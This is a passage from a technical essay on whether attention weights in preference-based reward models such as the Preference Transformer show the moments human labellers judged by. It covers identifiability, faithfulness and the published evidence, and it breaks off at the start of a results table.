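# Whether learned attention weights reveal which moments humans judged by

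## What the attention weights are and what they are said to show

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, without a hand-written formula for good behaviour. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A model learns to predict these picks by assigning a number, called a reward, to each moment of behaviour. The agent then trains to collect as much reward as it can. Some of these models also give each moment a learned attention weight. Researchers have interpreted peaks in these weights as the moments the person judged by. Knowing those moments would be useful because the person doesn't give reasons for their pick.

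*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of such a comparison. A simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, and two clips each show three seconds (100 timesteps) of its movement. In one clip the robot is closer to the goal but has flipped over, while in the other it is farther away but has not flipped. The human labeller prefers the robot that has not flipped. A scripted teacher, a program that labels pairs by a known rule, prefers the flipped robot because it is closer to the goal. The rule here is to choose the clip with the larger sum of the task's built-in reward.

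The dataset stores only the two clips and a single label, which is 0 or 1 to indicate the preferred clip or 0.5 for a tie, with no mention of the flip. Kim and colleagues can say the flip was the reason for the label because they labelled the clips themselves, under instructions to mark down a robot that falls, even if it is closer to the goal.

### Summed rewards and the case against equal weights

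The usual way to predict such labels goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who asked people to compare clips one to two seconds long. A clip, or segment, is a sequence of states and actions, $\sigma = ((s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_H,a_H))$. The state describes the robot and its surroundings at one timestep, and the action is the command the robot carries out. A neural network gives each step a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. The preference predictor adds up the rewards of each segment and compares the totals:

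$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\right)+\exp\left(\sum_t r(s^0_t,a^0_t)\right)}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to". This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and estimates scores from paired comparisons. The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the predictor gave a low probability to the clip the person picked.

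Every step has the same weight in the total. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues say this could be read as modelling a person who doesn't care when things happen in the clip, and that other choices would also be reasonable. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes this equal-weight sum, which it calls partial return, as the most common preference model.

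Kim and colleagues object to two assumptions in it. One is that the reward of a step depends only on the state and action at that step (the Markov assumption). People watch a clip in order, so an earlier event can affect how they rate a later one. If the task is a double backflip, the value of a landing depends on how many rotations came before it. The other assumption is that every step carries equal weight. Against this, they cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on people's sensitivity to remarkable moments, and an eye-tracking study of video-game players, who took longer to react and moved their eyes more in states that could bring a large reward or penalty. The people in that study were playing rather than comparing recordings, so it supports the point only by analogy.

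Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also appeal to Kahneman and add an argument about training. The loss needs only the preferred clip's total reward to be higher. Once it is, they write, the loss stops pushing the two totals apart, and most steps settle at similar, average rewards. The push actually weakens rather than stops. Its strength is one minus the probability given to the correct answer, so it is 0.5 when the totals are tied and still about 0.05 when the preferred clip leads by 3. But they are right that nothing in the loss depends on which steps supply the lead.

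An equal-weight sum can still represent a decisive flip. Suppose the robot earns 0.05 on each of ninety good steps and −1 on each of ten steps upside down. The total is 4.5 − 10 = −5.5, so the flip makes the total negative even without weights. Weights also let the same reward count for more in one clip than in another. Preference labels alone do not determine how much a predictor relies on rewards and how much on weights to fit them.

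Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, agree that people do not judge by partial return alone, but their rival fix keeps the weights equal and changes the quantity being summed. In their example, two cars are near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet, and the other escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the speeding car because the scrape has already reduced the reward and the crash has not. Knox and colleagues expect most readers to prefer the other car. They propose summing regret instead, which is how much worse the chosen action at each step is than the best one available, counting everything that should follow from each.

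Regret can explain the car example while weighting every step equally. So if summed reward predicts the wrong preference for a pair, that doesn't by itself show that people weight moments unequally. Regret could also explain the flipped robot example, because a robot on its back has poor prospects however close it is to the goal.

### Attention

Attention weights come from a mechanism that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) made the basis of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. An attention layer takes in a list of vectors, one for each position, such as a word in a sentence or a timestep in a clip. For each position, the layer returns a blend of information from the whole list.

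It works as follows. The layer multiplies each input vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To compute the output for position $i$, it takes the query of position $i$ and forms its dot product with the key of every position. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way.) That gives one score per position. The softmax function then turns the scores $a_1,\dots,a_H$ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

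$$\mathrm{softmax}(a)_t = \frac{e^{a_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{a_{t'}}}$$

The softmax turns scores of 2, 0 and 1, for instance, into attention weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The output for position $i$ is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Vaswani and colleagues also divide the scores by the square root of the dimension of the key vectors, because very large scores reduce the softmax's gradient to almost zero, which hinders learning.

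Training changes the matrices to improve the final prediction, and the layer computes new weights for each input. Nobody sets the weights or supplies correct ones to learn from.

Self-attention takes its queries, keys and values from the same list. In causal self-attention, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so they get zero weight and position $t$ can draw only on positions up to $t$. Bidirectional self-attention has no such mask. A layer may also run several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

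The idea that attention weights might help explain a model is as old as the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues mention as a side benefit that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models".

### The Preference Transformer, step by step

Kim and colleagues use both forms of self-attention, one after the other.

A segment of $H$ steps enters the model as $2H$ vectors, one for each state and one for each action. The state and action of each timestep share a learned position vector, which marks their place in the segment. A causal transformer of the GPT type turns these inputs into one vector $x_t$ per timestep. The published experiments use a small transformer, with one layer, four heads and vectors of 256 numbers. Its causal mask makes $x_t$ depend only on the segment up to $t$, so $x_{60}$ can carry information about step 60 and any of the 59 steps before it.

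The next layer, which Kim and colleagues call the preference attention layer, has a single head and no mask. It maps each $x_t$ to a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value. The value is a single number, $r_t$, rather than the vector used in an ordinary transformer, and it is the per-step reward. Since $x_t$ depends on everything up to $t$, so does $r_t$, which is how the design drops the Markov assumption.

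The layer then does what any attention layer does. For each position $i$ it forms a weighted average of all the rewards in the clip:

$$z_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathrm{softmax}\left(\{\langle q_i,k_{t'}\rangle\}_{t'=1}^{H}\right)_t \, r_t$$

where $\langle q_i,k_{t'}\rangle$ is the dot product. That gives $H$ different averages of the same $H$ rewards. The model takes the plain mean of them, and rearranging the sum leaves one weight for each step:

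$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} z_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t r_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\mathrm{softmax}\left(\{\langle q_i,k_{t'}\rangle\}_{t'=1}^{H}\right)_t$$

The attention weights form a square table with one row for each query and one column for each step. Every row sums to 1. The importance weight $w_t$ is the average of column $t$, so the importance weights of a segment also sum to 1, and none is negative. With three steps and the rows (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the importance weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the rewards are −1, 2 and 0.5, the score is −0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.1, whereas equal weights would give 0.5.

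The weighted sum is the segment's score, and the two scores go into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the plain totals:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t w^1_t r^1_t\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t w^1_t r^1_t\right)+\exp\left(\sum_t w^0_t r^0_t\right)}$$

Training uses the same loss and labels as before, with one label for each pair of clips. The rewards and weights are by-products of fitting those labels.

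Kim and colleagues describe the older predictor as the special case in which every weight is 1. In the network as built, however, the weights sum to 1, so the score is an average reward instead of a total, and equal weighting in a 100-step clip gives each step a weight of 0.01. The difference is harmless for clips of equal length, since the network can learn rewards a hundred times larger. But a "high" weight in a plot is high compared with 0.01.

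A high weight also does not always mean a large effect on the segment's score, because the effect depends on the step's reward as well as its weight. If a step's reward equals the segment's score, removing the step's weight and sharing it among the other steps in proportion to their weights leaves the score unchanged.

When Kim and colleagues train a robot, they give it only the learned reward $r_t$, not the weights. The weights shape the rewards only while the predictor is being trained, so how well the robot walks is at best indirect evidence about whether the weights mean anything.

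Finally, the network computes each clip's weights from that clip alone, so they stay the same whatever clip it is compared with. The network combines the two clips only in the last formula, after scoring each one. The labeller, by contrast, judges a pair, so which feature of a clip counts depends on the other clip. In the maze tasks, Kim and colleagues told labellers that the robot should reach the goal as soon as possible without wandering or falling, and that if two robots were almost tied on that, they should go by the distance each had moved. The flip may therefore decide the label when the flipped robot is compared with one that stays on its feet, and distance may decide it when both robots have flipped, but the first robot's clip gets the same importance weights in both comparisons.

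### The claim and its two links

After inspecting plots of the weights on maze clips, Kim and colleagues conclude that the preference attention layer "can indeed capture the events critical to the human decision". Elsewhere, they say the weights are well aligned with human intent.

Two later papers make related claims. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) treats attention weights as approximations of each state's importance, although its transformer learns to predict the next state, not the label. *PrefMoE* (2026), which presents a newer transformer for preference data, says that parts of its network capture temporal structures that influence human judgments, such as whether a key event occurs or the task is completed. Gao and colleagues, however, write that the Preference Transformer's weights are difficult to interpret because the model learns only from whole-clip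 labels. They derive weights from similarity to expert demonstrations instead.

Attention weights can show which moments a person judged by only if the weights explain why the model made its prediction, and the model predicted the person's label for the same reasons the person chose it.

Research on explaining language models has terms for describing how weights relate to a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's output, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. To show how easily the two are confused, they imagine a tool that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong.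 Users would soon do better with the tool because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights would show nothing about how the model reached any answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that plausibility is better seen as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation than as a property of the explanation.

A weight plot that peaks at the moment of a flip looks right because a reader would also have marked the robot down for flipping. This agreement makes the plot plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against ever using plausibility to test faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches the model's workings, because people who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

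The weights of the Preference Transformer are faithful by construction only in the last stage of the computation, where they multiply the rewards in the formula that produces the score. Most of the computation comes earlier. A flip at step 40 can change the vector $x_t$ of every later step, which changes the later rewards and, through the queries and keys, the weights of the whole clip. A peak at step 60 may then reflect what happened at step 40. Jacovi and Goldberg treat the claim that a design is inherently interpretable as one to be tested like any other, and they name attention as an example. They also recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and on which tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

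Accurate predictions also don't show which features a person judged by. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses a causal diagram to separate the features of a clip that cause the preference from those that only correlate with the causes in the data. A model can predict labels well from the correlated features alone, including labels it has not trained on. Some causes may also never reach the model. In the maze task, a labeller watches a rendered video, while the predictor gets lists of states and actions.

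A robot flipped on its back also stops making progress. If nearly every flip in the data comes with a standstill, a predictor that responds only to standstills will give almost the same answers as one that responds to flips. Its weights might peak during the standstill and so correctly show what the model responds to, but not what the labeller objected to, which was the flip. The weights can also mislead when the model responds to flips as the labeller did. The model might give the flipped steps such a low reward that a modest weight is enough, and put its highest weights on other steps.

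### What "judged by" can mean

Even when both links hold, researchers still need to specify what the weights should match in human judgment, because "the moment a person judged by" has at least three meanings.

It can mean the moment the person looked at most closely. The video-game study that Kim and colleagues cite is about this. An eye tracker can test it by recording where people look, and for how long, while they compare clips. But people look closely at things that are confusing or fast as well as at things that matter to their judgment. A flip is easy to see, so a labeller might take it in at a glance and spend the rest of the clip working out which way the other robot is heading.

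The moment a person judged by can mean the moment they say mattered, which can be tested by asking them. A preference label records which behaviour a person prefers but not why, so *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) also has labellers choose reason tags for the preferred path of a simulated off-road vehicle, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". These tags describe a clip as a whole, so a test of importance weights would need people to point to a time. People also may not know their own reasons. A labeller who has just read an instruction about falling could easily answer "it fell over", whether or not the fall decided their choice.

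And it can mean a decisive moment, one whose alteration would have changed the verdict or its probability. Testing this requires changing that part of the clip, leaving the rest alone, showing the pair again (to other people, or to the same people after a delay) and measuring how often the choice changes. People may not watch a decisive moment for long or mention it afterwards. Whether a moment is decisive also depends on the other clip in the pair, for the reason the maze instructions illustrate. Changing one moment at a time can miss an effect that several moments share. If the robot flips twice, cutting either flip may leave the verdict as it was, although the labeller would have chosen differently had there been no flip at all.

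Kim and colleagues' phrase "critical to the human decision" most naturally means decisive in this last sense. A match between the weights and people's gaze or stated reasons would be useful, but it would not prove that the heavily weighted moments were critical unless gaze or stated reasons turned out to track what changes the verdict.

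## What preference labels can and cannot determine about the weights

A predictor can mistake a standstill for a flip because the two nearly always occur together in its training clips. Adding clips in which they occur separately would correct this, but more data would not resolve every uncertainty about the weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, distinguish two reasons a model's internal quantities can remain uncertain. One is a problem of practical identifiability, in which the data are too scarce or too poor to determine the quantities. The other is a problem of structural identifiability, in which the form of the model may allow different values to produce exactly the same outputs, so no amount of data could determine which values are right.

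The Preference Transformer has both problems. Kim and colleagues collected 100 labels for medium-sized mazes and 1,000 for large ones. Each label has three possible values, so it carries at most 1.6 bits of information. The structural problem would remain even with unlimited labels. Kim and colleagues don't discuss it, but most of it follows from their formulas with a little algebra.

### One number per clip

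Write $S$ for a segment's score, $\sum_t w_t r_t$. The preference formula then becomes

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S^1-S^0)}}$$

so a label bears only on the gap between two scores. Suppose many labellers judge the same pair and 82% of them choose segment 1. The gap is then $\ln(0.82/0.18)$, or about 1.5. With enough comparisons linking all the clips, this method would give every clip a score, up to one constant added to all of them.

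Even this much assumes that labellers make mistakes exactly as the formula describes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that the size of the gap between two clips' scores can be inferred only from how often labellers choose the lower-scoring clip. If they always chose the higher-scoring one, their labels would reveal only the order of the scores.

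So labels can supply at most one number per clip, which the model builds from 100 rewards and 100 weights. As Nayak and colleagues note, comparisons therefore constrain the relative ordering of clips and "do not uniquely identify the per-step reward function". The weights are even less well determined, because they affect the score only by multiplying rewards that are themselves uncertain.

### Different weights, same score

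Suppose, generously, that the rewards were known. The weights of a 100-step segment would still have to satisfy only two equations:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} w_t = 1, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{100} w_t r_t = S$$

If the rewards are not all equal, the two equations are independent, so the weights can move in 100 − 2 = 98 independent directions without changing the score. The only other limit is that no weight may be negative.

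In the earlier clip, with ninety good steps at 0.05 and ten flipped steps at −1, equal weights give a score of −0.055. That score fixes the total weight of the flipped steps at 0.1, but not how they share it (nine free directions) or how the good steps share the other 0.9 (eighty-nine more). A predictor could put almost all of the 0.9 on a single uneventful step. A plot of its weights would then show a huge spike where nothing happens, but its predictions would be the same as with equal weights.

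This is a special case of a result about transformers. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) call the attention weights for an input identifiable if the attention head's output determines them uniquely. They prove that for an input of $d_s$ positions and value vectors of $d_v$ numbers, the weights that produce the same output form a set of at least $d_s - d_v - 1$ dimensions, even when the weights must be positive and sum to 1. In BERT, the language model they studied, each value vector has 64 numbers, so the weights can vary without changing the output only when the input is longer than 65 tokens. In the preference attention layer, each value is a single reward, so the weights can vary in at least 100 − 1 − 1 = 98 dimensions for a 100-step clip, and in at least one dimension for any clip of three steps or more.

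A trained network computes one definite set of attention weights for each clip, but a network with quite different weights could have fitted the labels equally well.

Bhardwaj and colleagues object that Brunner and colleagues examined only half of the computation. Alternative weights matter only if some queries and keys can produce them, and the table of scores that goes into the softmax can't have a rank (the number of linearly independent rows) above the length of a key vector. They trained a classifier on film reviews and, for each review of 66 to 128 tokens, constructed 1,000 alternative attention tables that would have left the head's output unchanged. Each one required scores with a rank above 64, the head's maximum.

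The objection doesn't help here, because the Preference Transformer's key vectors have 256 numbers, more than the clips have steps. The importance weights are also only the column averages of the attention table, which are much easier to produce than the whole table. If every step has the same query $q$ and the keys satisfy $\langle q,k_t\rangle = \ln w_t$, then every row of the table equals the desired weights $w_t$, whatever they are, and the scores have rank 1. Keys of a single number would therefore be enough for any one clip. Producing the desired weights for every clip with one set of learned matrices is harder.

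Brunner and colleagues propose a correction called effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. Raw attention in BERT's middle layers peaks at the marker that separates sentences. This peak disappears in effective attention, which means that it contributed nothing to the output and that reading it as a sign of importance would be a mistake.

In the preference attention layer, though, the repair removes everything of interest. When each value is a single number, the only part of the weight vector that affects the score is the part parallel to the rewards, so effective attention comes out as

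$$w^{\text{eff}}_t = \frac{S}{\sum_{t'} r_{t'}^2}\, r_t$$

which is the list of rewards again, rescaled. It contains no separate information about importance. Effective weights can also be negative, and they need not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) addresses this with another projection, called efficient attention, which does give a probability distribution. Rules of this kind pick one representative from all the weights that give the same output. The rule makes that choice, however, and the labels have no part in it.

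### The last reward can absorb any change of weights

The rewards are not known either, and this makes the freedom much larger. The reward of the last step, $r_H$, may depend on the whole clip. Take any trained predictor with scores $S$. Replace its weights with any others, $w'_t$, that leave the last step a positive weight. Keep all the rewards except the last, and set that one to

$$r'_H = \frac{S-\sum_{t<H} w'_t r_t}{w'_H}$$

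The new score is $\sum_{t<H} w'_t r_t + w'_H r'_H = S$. This holds for every clip, so the two predictors agree on every comparison between clips of that length. The last weight must be nonzero, which is always true because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.

The new weights can be 0.01 for every step, so every Preference Transformer has an equal-weight version that makes exactly the same predictions. Even perfect accuracy on human labels would therefore not show that people weigh moments unequally, or that a model needs unequal weights to predict the labels.

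This could mislead a reader of a weight plot. Suppose the robot in a four-step clip flips at step 2 and has come to rest by step 4. Two predictors, A and B, score the clip as follows.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weight | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| A: reward | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | |
| A: weight × reward | 0.1 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| B: weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | |
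| B: reward | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1.5 | |
| B: weight × reward | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.9 | −1.0 |

The formula above gives predictor B a last reward of (−1.0 + 0.1)/0.6 = −1.5. When this clip is compared with one that scores 0.5, both predictors give the higher-scoring clip a 0.82 probability of being preferred. Yet someone who inspected predictor A would report that the labeller judged by the flip, and someone who inspected B would report that it was by how the clip ended.

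If the rewards were fixed at A's values, the score would restrict the weight of step 2 to between one half and two thirds, and no other step could have a larger weight. B can put the largest weight on a different step only because it can also change the last reward.

To train a robot, Kim and colleagues feed the network the most recent 100 steps and use the reward it gives the last step. A and B would therefore train robots on different rewards, even though no label could be evidence for one over the other. Comparing how well the robots learn might give a reason to prefer one predictor, but it would test only the reward at the end of the window.

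### Rewards have no natural zero

A plot of the products $w_t r_t$, which the model adds up to score a clip, depends on an arbitrary constant. Adding $c$ to every reward raises every clip's score by $c$, because the weights sum to 1. The gap between any two clips stays the same, and so does every prediction, but each product changes by $c\,w_t$, which differs from step to step.

Adding 3 to A's rewards gives 4, 1, 3 and 4, and the products become 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The flip, previously the only step that counted against the clip, now ties with step 3 for the largest contribution in its favour. A's score is 2.0, the other clip's score is 3.5, and the probability is still 0.82.

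If the layer that produces the rewards includes a constant term, the gradient of the loss with respect to that term is always zero, so its value depends only on initialisation and regularisation. It is therefore not significant that a curve of learned rewards crosses zero, rather than some other value, at the moment of a flip.

Measuring each reward against the clip's own score $S$ removes the problem, because the quantity $w_t(r_t - S)$ doesn't change when every reward shifts by the same amount. For A, its values are 0.2, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which correctly identifies step 2 as the one that pulls the score down. For B, they are 0.2, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, so step 4 pulls the score down most. This quantity describes a single predictor better, but it can't be used to determine which of the two predictors is right about the labeller.

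### A peak can come later than its cause

The position of a peak is also uncertain, because each vector $x_t$ mixes in earlier steps. Brunner and colleagues measured the extent of such mixing in BERT by calculating how sensitive each internal vector was to small changes in each input word, and expressed the results as shares of the total. After one layer, the median share of the word at the vector's own position was 30.6%. After the last of the twelve layers it was 10.7%, and for 30% of the positions some other word had a larger share. Most of the mixing was between close neighbours.

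These figures don't apply directly to the Preference Transformer, because it has only one causal layer before its preference attention and processes robot movements instead of words.

In principle, a predictor's weights could shift later without changing its scores. Any predictor can be converted into one that gives each step the weight and reward the original gave to the step 20 places earlier. The causal mask allows this, since every $x_t$ may contain information about step $t-20$. The first 20 steps get weights close to zero, and the last step gets the remaining weight from the end of the original clip, with a reward that keeps the score the same. Every earlier peak moves 20 steps to the right, which is 0.6 seconds of a three-second clip. A plot of the weights could then show the spike for a flip at the moment the robot tries to get up.

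An event can change the weights of earlier steps but not their rewards. The reward $r_t$ has no access to later steps, whereas each weight depends on the queries of the whole clip, so a flip at step 60 could raise the weight of step 30.

### What training selects

All of these alternatives are mathematically possible, but a defender of the weights can reply that no one would ever train most of them. The published network is small, and Kim and colleagues trained it for 10,000 steps with weight decay, which continually shrinks the learned matrices, and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network. It also uses the same matrices at every position in the clip. To behave like predictor B, it would have to learn to compute a special reward for the last position from a position vector and a summary of the whole clip. Learning to treat a flip the same way wherever it happens looks much simpler.

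The reply has some force because of how training changes the rewards and the attention. The score's slope with respect to the reward at step $t$ is $w_t$. If all rows of the attention table are alike, its slope with respect to step $t$'s attention score before the softmax is $w_t(r_t-S)$. When the labeller rejects a clip, training lowers the clip's score by reducing rewards, most of all where the weight is already high, and by shifting attention towards steps with rewards below the clip's average. Across hundreds of labels, flips occur at different times but mostly in rejected clips, so updates tied to what flips have in common add up, while accidental ones tend to cancel. A peak at a flip could therefore form because flips help to predict the labeller's choices.

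The same slopes also reinforce an existing peak. If the labeller rejects the four-step clip, the push on A's attention is strongest at step 2, and A's reward at that step falls six times as fast as at step 1. In B, both pushes are strongest at step 4. The same label would therefore strengthen a different peak in each predictor, so the final position of a peak may depend on its initial position. In the real network, the pushes act through shared matrices, so they also depend on the other clips.

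Weight decay also affects the attention weights, because it pushes the network to fit the labels with small matrices. If the query and key matrices shrink to zero, every attention score is zero and every attention weight is 0.01. If the value matrix shrinks, so do the rewards. The network can fit the labels with uneven rewards or uneven attention weights, and which of these needs smaller matrices depends on the architecture and the settings, not on the labellers.

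Evidence from other transformers suggests that ordinary training doesn't reliably produce meaningful attention. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) summarises three mathematical studies. Wen and colleagues found that standard training on recognising properly nested brackets can lead to very different solutions, including layers with almost random attention and high accuracy. Li and colleagues found that a transformer trained on text with a topic structure nearly reaches the best possible loss even when its attention is fixed to be uniform, because other parts of the network compensate. Cui and colleagues found two solutions to a simple counting task, one in which attention depends on the content of the input and one in which it mostly doesn't. Brunner and colleagues cite Pruthi and colleagues, who deliberately trained models to display different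 attention with little loss of accuracy.

These networks show that training does not always find the informative solution, even when one exists. But they were not preference predictors, and a network trained on robot clips may do better.

So reading a weight plot as evidence of the labeller's reasons assumes that, among all the predictors that fit the labels, the network's architecture and training tend to produce one whose peaks fall where those reasons were. This may be true, but the labels can't support it, since all these predictors fit them equally well. Collecting more labels would make the scores more precise without narrowing the set of predictors. Retraining the network from several random starting points would test whether the peaks are stable. Movement between runs would cast doubt on the reading, but stable peaks might only reflect the same built-in bias in every run.

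### Constraints that would narrow the choice

Instead of relying on the network's biases, one can restrict the model explicitly. For text classifiers, Bhardwaj and colleagues made the value vectors at least as long as the longest input, using 512 numbers instead of 64, with little or no loss of accuracy on ten datasets. This removes the freedom that Brunner and colleagues described. The same restriction can't be applied to the Preference Transformer, because each value has to be a single number to serve as the reward.

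Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, would prevent the last step from receiving all the credit. Skalse and colleagues study such rewards with the weighting over time fixed in advance. They assume a labeller who compares stretches of behaviour of every length, including single steps and an empty stretch, and who errs as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every step that can occur.

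If the labeller sees only complete runs from the start, the timing becomes uncertain again. Suppose a robot moves from A to B to C and gets a reward of 0 for the first move and 1 for the second. Adding 1 for arriving at B and subtracting 1 for leaving it changes the rewards to 1 and 0, with the same total. This is called potential shaping, and it works the same way with discounting. Comparisons of complete runs can't detect it as long as every starting state has the same potential. So even without attention weights, preferences may not show when the robot earned its reward. Kim and colleagues' clips are all 100-step segments rather than complete runs, and Skalse and colleagues leave open how restricting the length affects what preferences can determine.

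Preference labels could determine the relative weights if each step's reward and attention score both depended on that step alone, provided that people judge by a weighted average. Markovian rewards alone would not be enough, because each weight could still depend on the whole clip and compensate for the restriction on rewards. For example, suppose a clip of steady walking scores 1, a clip of lying flipped scores −2, and a clip with half of each scores −1. Equal weights would give the mixed clip −0.5, so the flipped half must have two thirds of the weight, which means that each flipped step counts twice as much as a walking step. However, a labeller who judges by regret, not by a weighted average, might produce the same three scores. A model restricted in this way also can't represent the tasks for which Kim and colleagues dropped the Markov assumption, such as the double backflip.

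Sparse weights, with all but a few steps at or near zero, give clean plots, but sparsity needs to be combined with a limit on what the rewards can depend on. Sparsity would help if the rewards were fixed. In the four-step example, with A's rewards and only two non-zero weights, three solutions remain, and all three include the flip. But if the last reward can depend on the whole clip, the sparsest solution puts all the weight on the last step and makes its reward equal to the score. That predictor fits any labels, and its weights don't show when things happened.

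The most direct way to narrow the range of weights that fit the preference labels is to supervise the weights themselves. The network then learns from both the labels and a target for the weights, such as moments that people marked or places where they looked. Gao and colleagues do something similar when they derive weights from similarity to expert demonstrations. Weights trained this way reflect whatever the extra data measure. If trained on gaze, they predict where people look, which may or may not be what decided the verdict. Agreement with people on the training clips would show only that the network had learned its target, so a test would need new clips and preferably new labellers.

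## Inspecting the weights of trained preference predictors

Preference labels don't determine the importance weights, so the case for reading the weights as evidence of which moments humans judged by depends on where they peak in trained networks. Kim and colleagues inspected their own network and found that the weights peaked in sensible places.

### The Preference Transformer's plots

The paper's main evidence is a figure showing two clips from one of the large mazes, each with curves for the per-step reward and the importance weight. In the first clip, the robot turns right and heads for the goal. The reward rises as the robot gets closer, and the weight spikes at the turn. In the second clip, the robot struggles to get out of a corner and then flips over. The rewards are low, and the weight spikes at the flip.

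These plots are better evidence than most attention plots. The weights here multiply the rewards in the last step before the score, so later layers can't undo their effect, as they can in many networks. The weight curve also has a different shape from the reward curve, so the weights don't just repeat the rewards. The peaks fall on one good event and one bad event, as they should if the weights measure importance rather than quality.

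Such a match would rarely happen by chance. If a turn or a flip takes up ten of a clip's 100 steps, a randomly placed peak would fall on it one time in ten, and two random peaks would both fall on their events one time in a hundred.

But this calculation assumes that Kim and colleagues decided which events were critical before they saw the curves. They report no such list and don't say how they chose the two clips or how often the peaks fell elsewhere. Most clips contain several events that a viewer could call critical. For example, a spike while the second robot was stuck in the corner would also have made sense. If a clip has four such events of ten steps each, a random peak has a 40% chance of landing on one of them. Someone who could pick the best two of twelve clips would then have a 98% chance of finding two matches. Nothing suggests that Kim and colleagues searched in this way, but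 two clips are too few to rule out luck and selection.

They also provide videos in which the border of the picture brightens when the weight is high. The videos add examples but no count, though one would be fairly easy to make. The simulator records the orientation of the robot's body, so a program could find every flip in the dataset and compare the average weight of flipped steps with 0.01, the average for all steps.

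### The labellers and their instructions

Kim and colleagues labelled the clips themselves because they think control tasks need labels from people who know robotics, and because crowd workers' labels can be noisy. Their written instructions listed the important events for every task. In the maze, labellers were to mark down falling, hovering and moving away from the goal. They were to look for unsteady landings by a one-legged hopping robot, and for moments when a two-legged walker was about to fall or walked abnormally, for instance on one leg. With a robot arm, they were to give priority to catching the object.

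The instructions strengthen the case for the weights in one respect, because they make it likely that falls affected the labels. Few preference datasets record what the labellers were trying to do. But the same team wrote the instructions, gave the labels and named the events in the plots, so a peak at a flip matches a reason the team already knew. Reading the weights would be most useful where nobody knows the labellers' reasons, and the plots don't include such a case.

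The labellers also worked fast. Kim and colleagues report one to two hours of human time for the 1,000 labels on the large mazes. That is 3.6 to 7.2 seconds per pair, enough to watch two three-second clips about once in sequence, or at most twice side by side. (Some of the other reported times look wrong. Several datasets have 500 pairs and at most ten minutes of labelling, which leaves 1.2 seconds per pair, less than the length of one clip.)

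Kim and colleagues did not track where the labellers looked during those seconds or ask them which moment had mattered, so they have no separate record of how the labellers reached their decisions. They base their claim that the weights capture the events critical to the decision on comparing the curves with their own later view of the clip.

### What better policies show

The other argument for the Preference Transformer is that robots trained on its rewards behave better. Kim and colleagues trained their robots with implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. They compared the Preference Transformer with two predictors that give every step equal weight. One is an MLP, a simple network that sees one step at a time. The other is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the steps in order and carries a summary forward.

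Two later papers ran the Preference Transformer again. *PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a new model, using Kim and colleagues' human labels for the maze and locomotion tasks and new human labels for Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks. Gao and colleagues compared the Preference Transformer with the MLP on eight Meta-World tasks. In the table, maze and locomotion scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert, and robot-arm scores are success rates in percent. Each figure is an average over several tasks.

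| Study | Tasks | Labels per task | MLP | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
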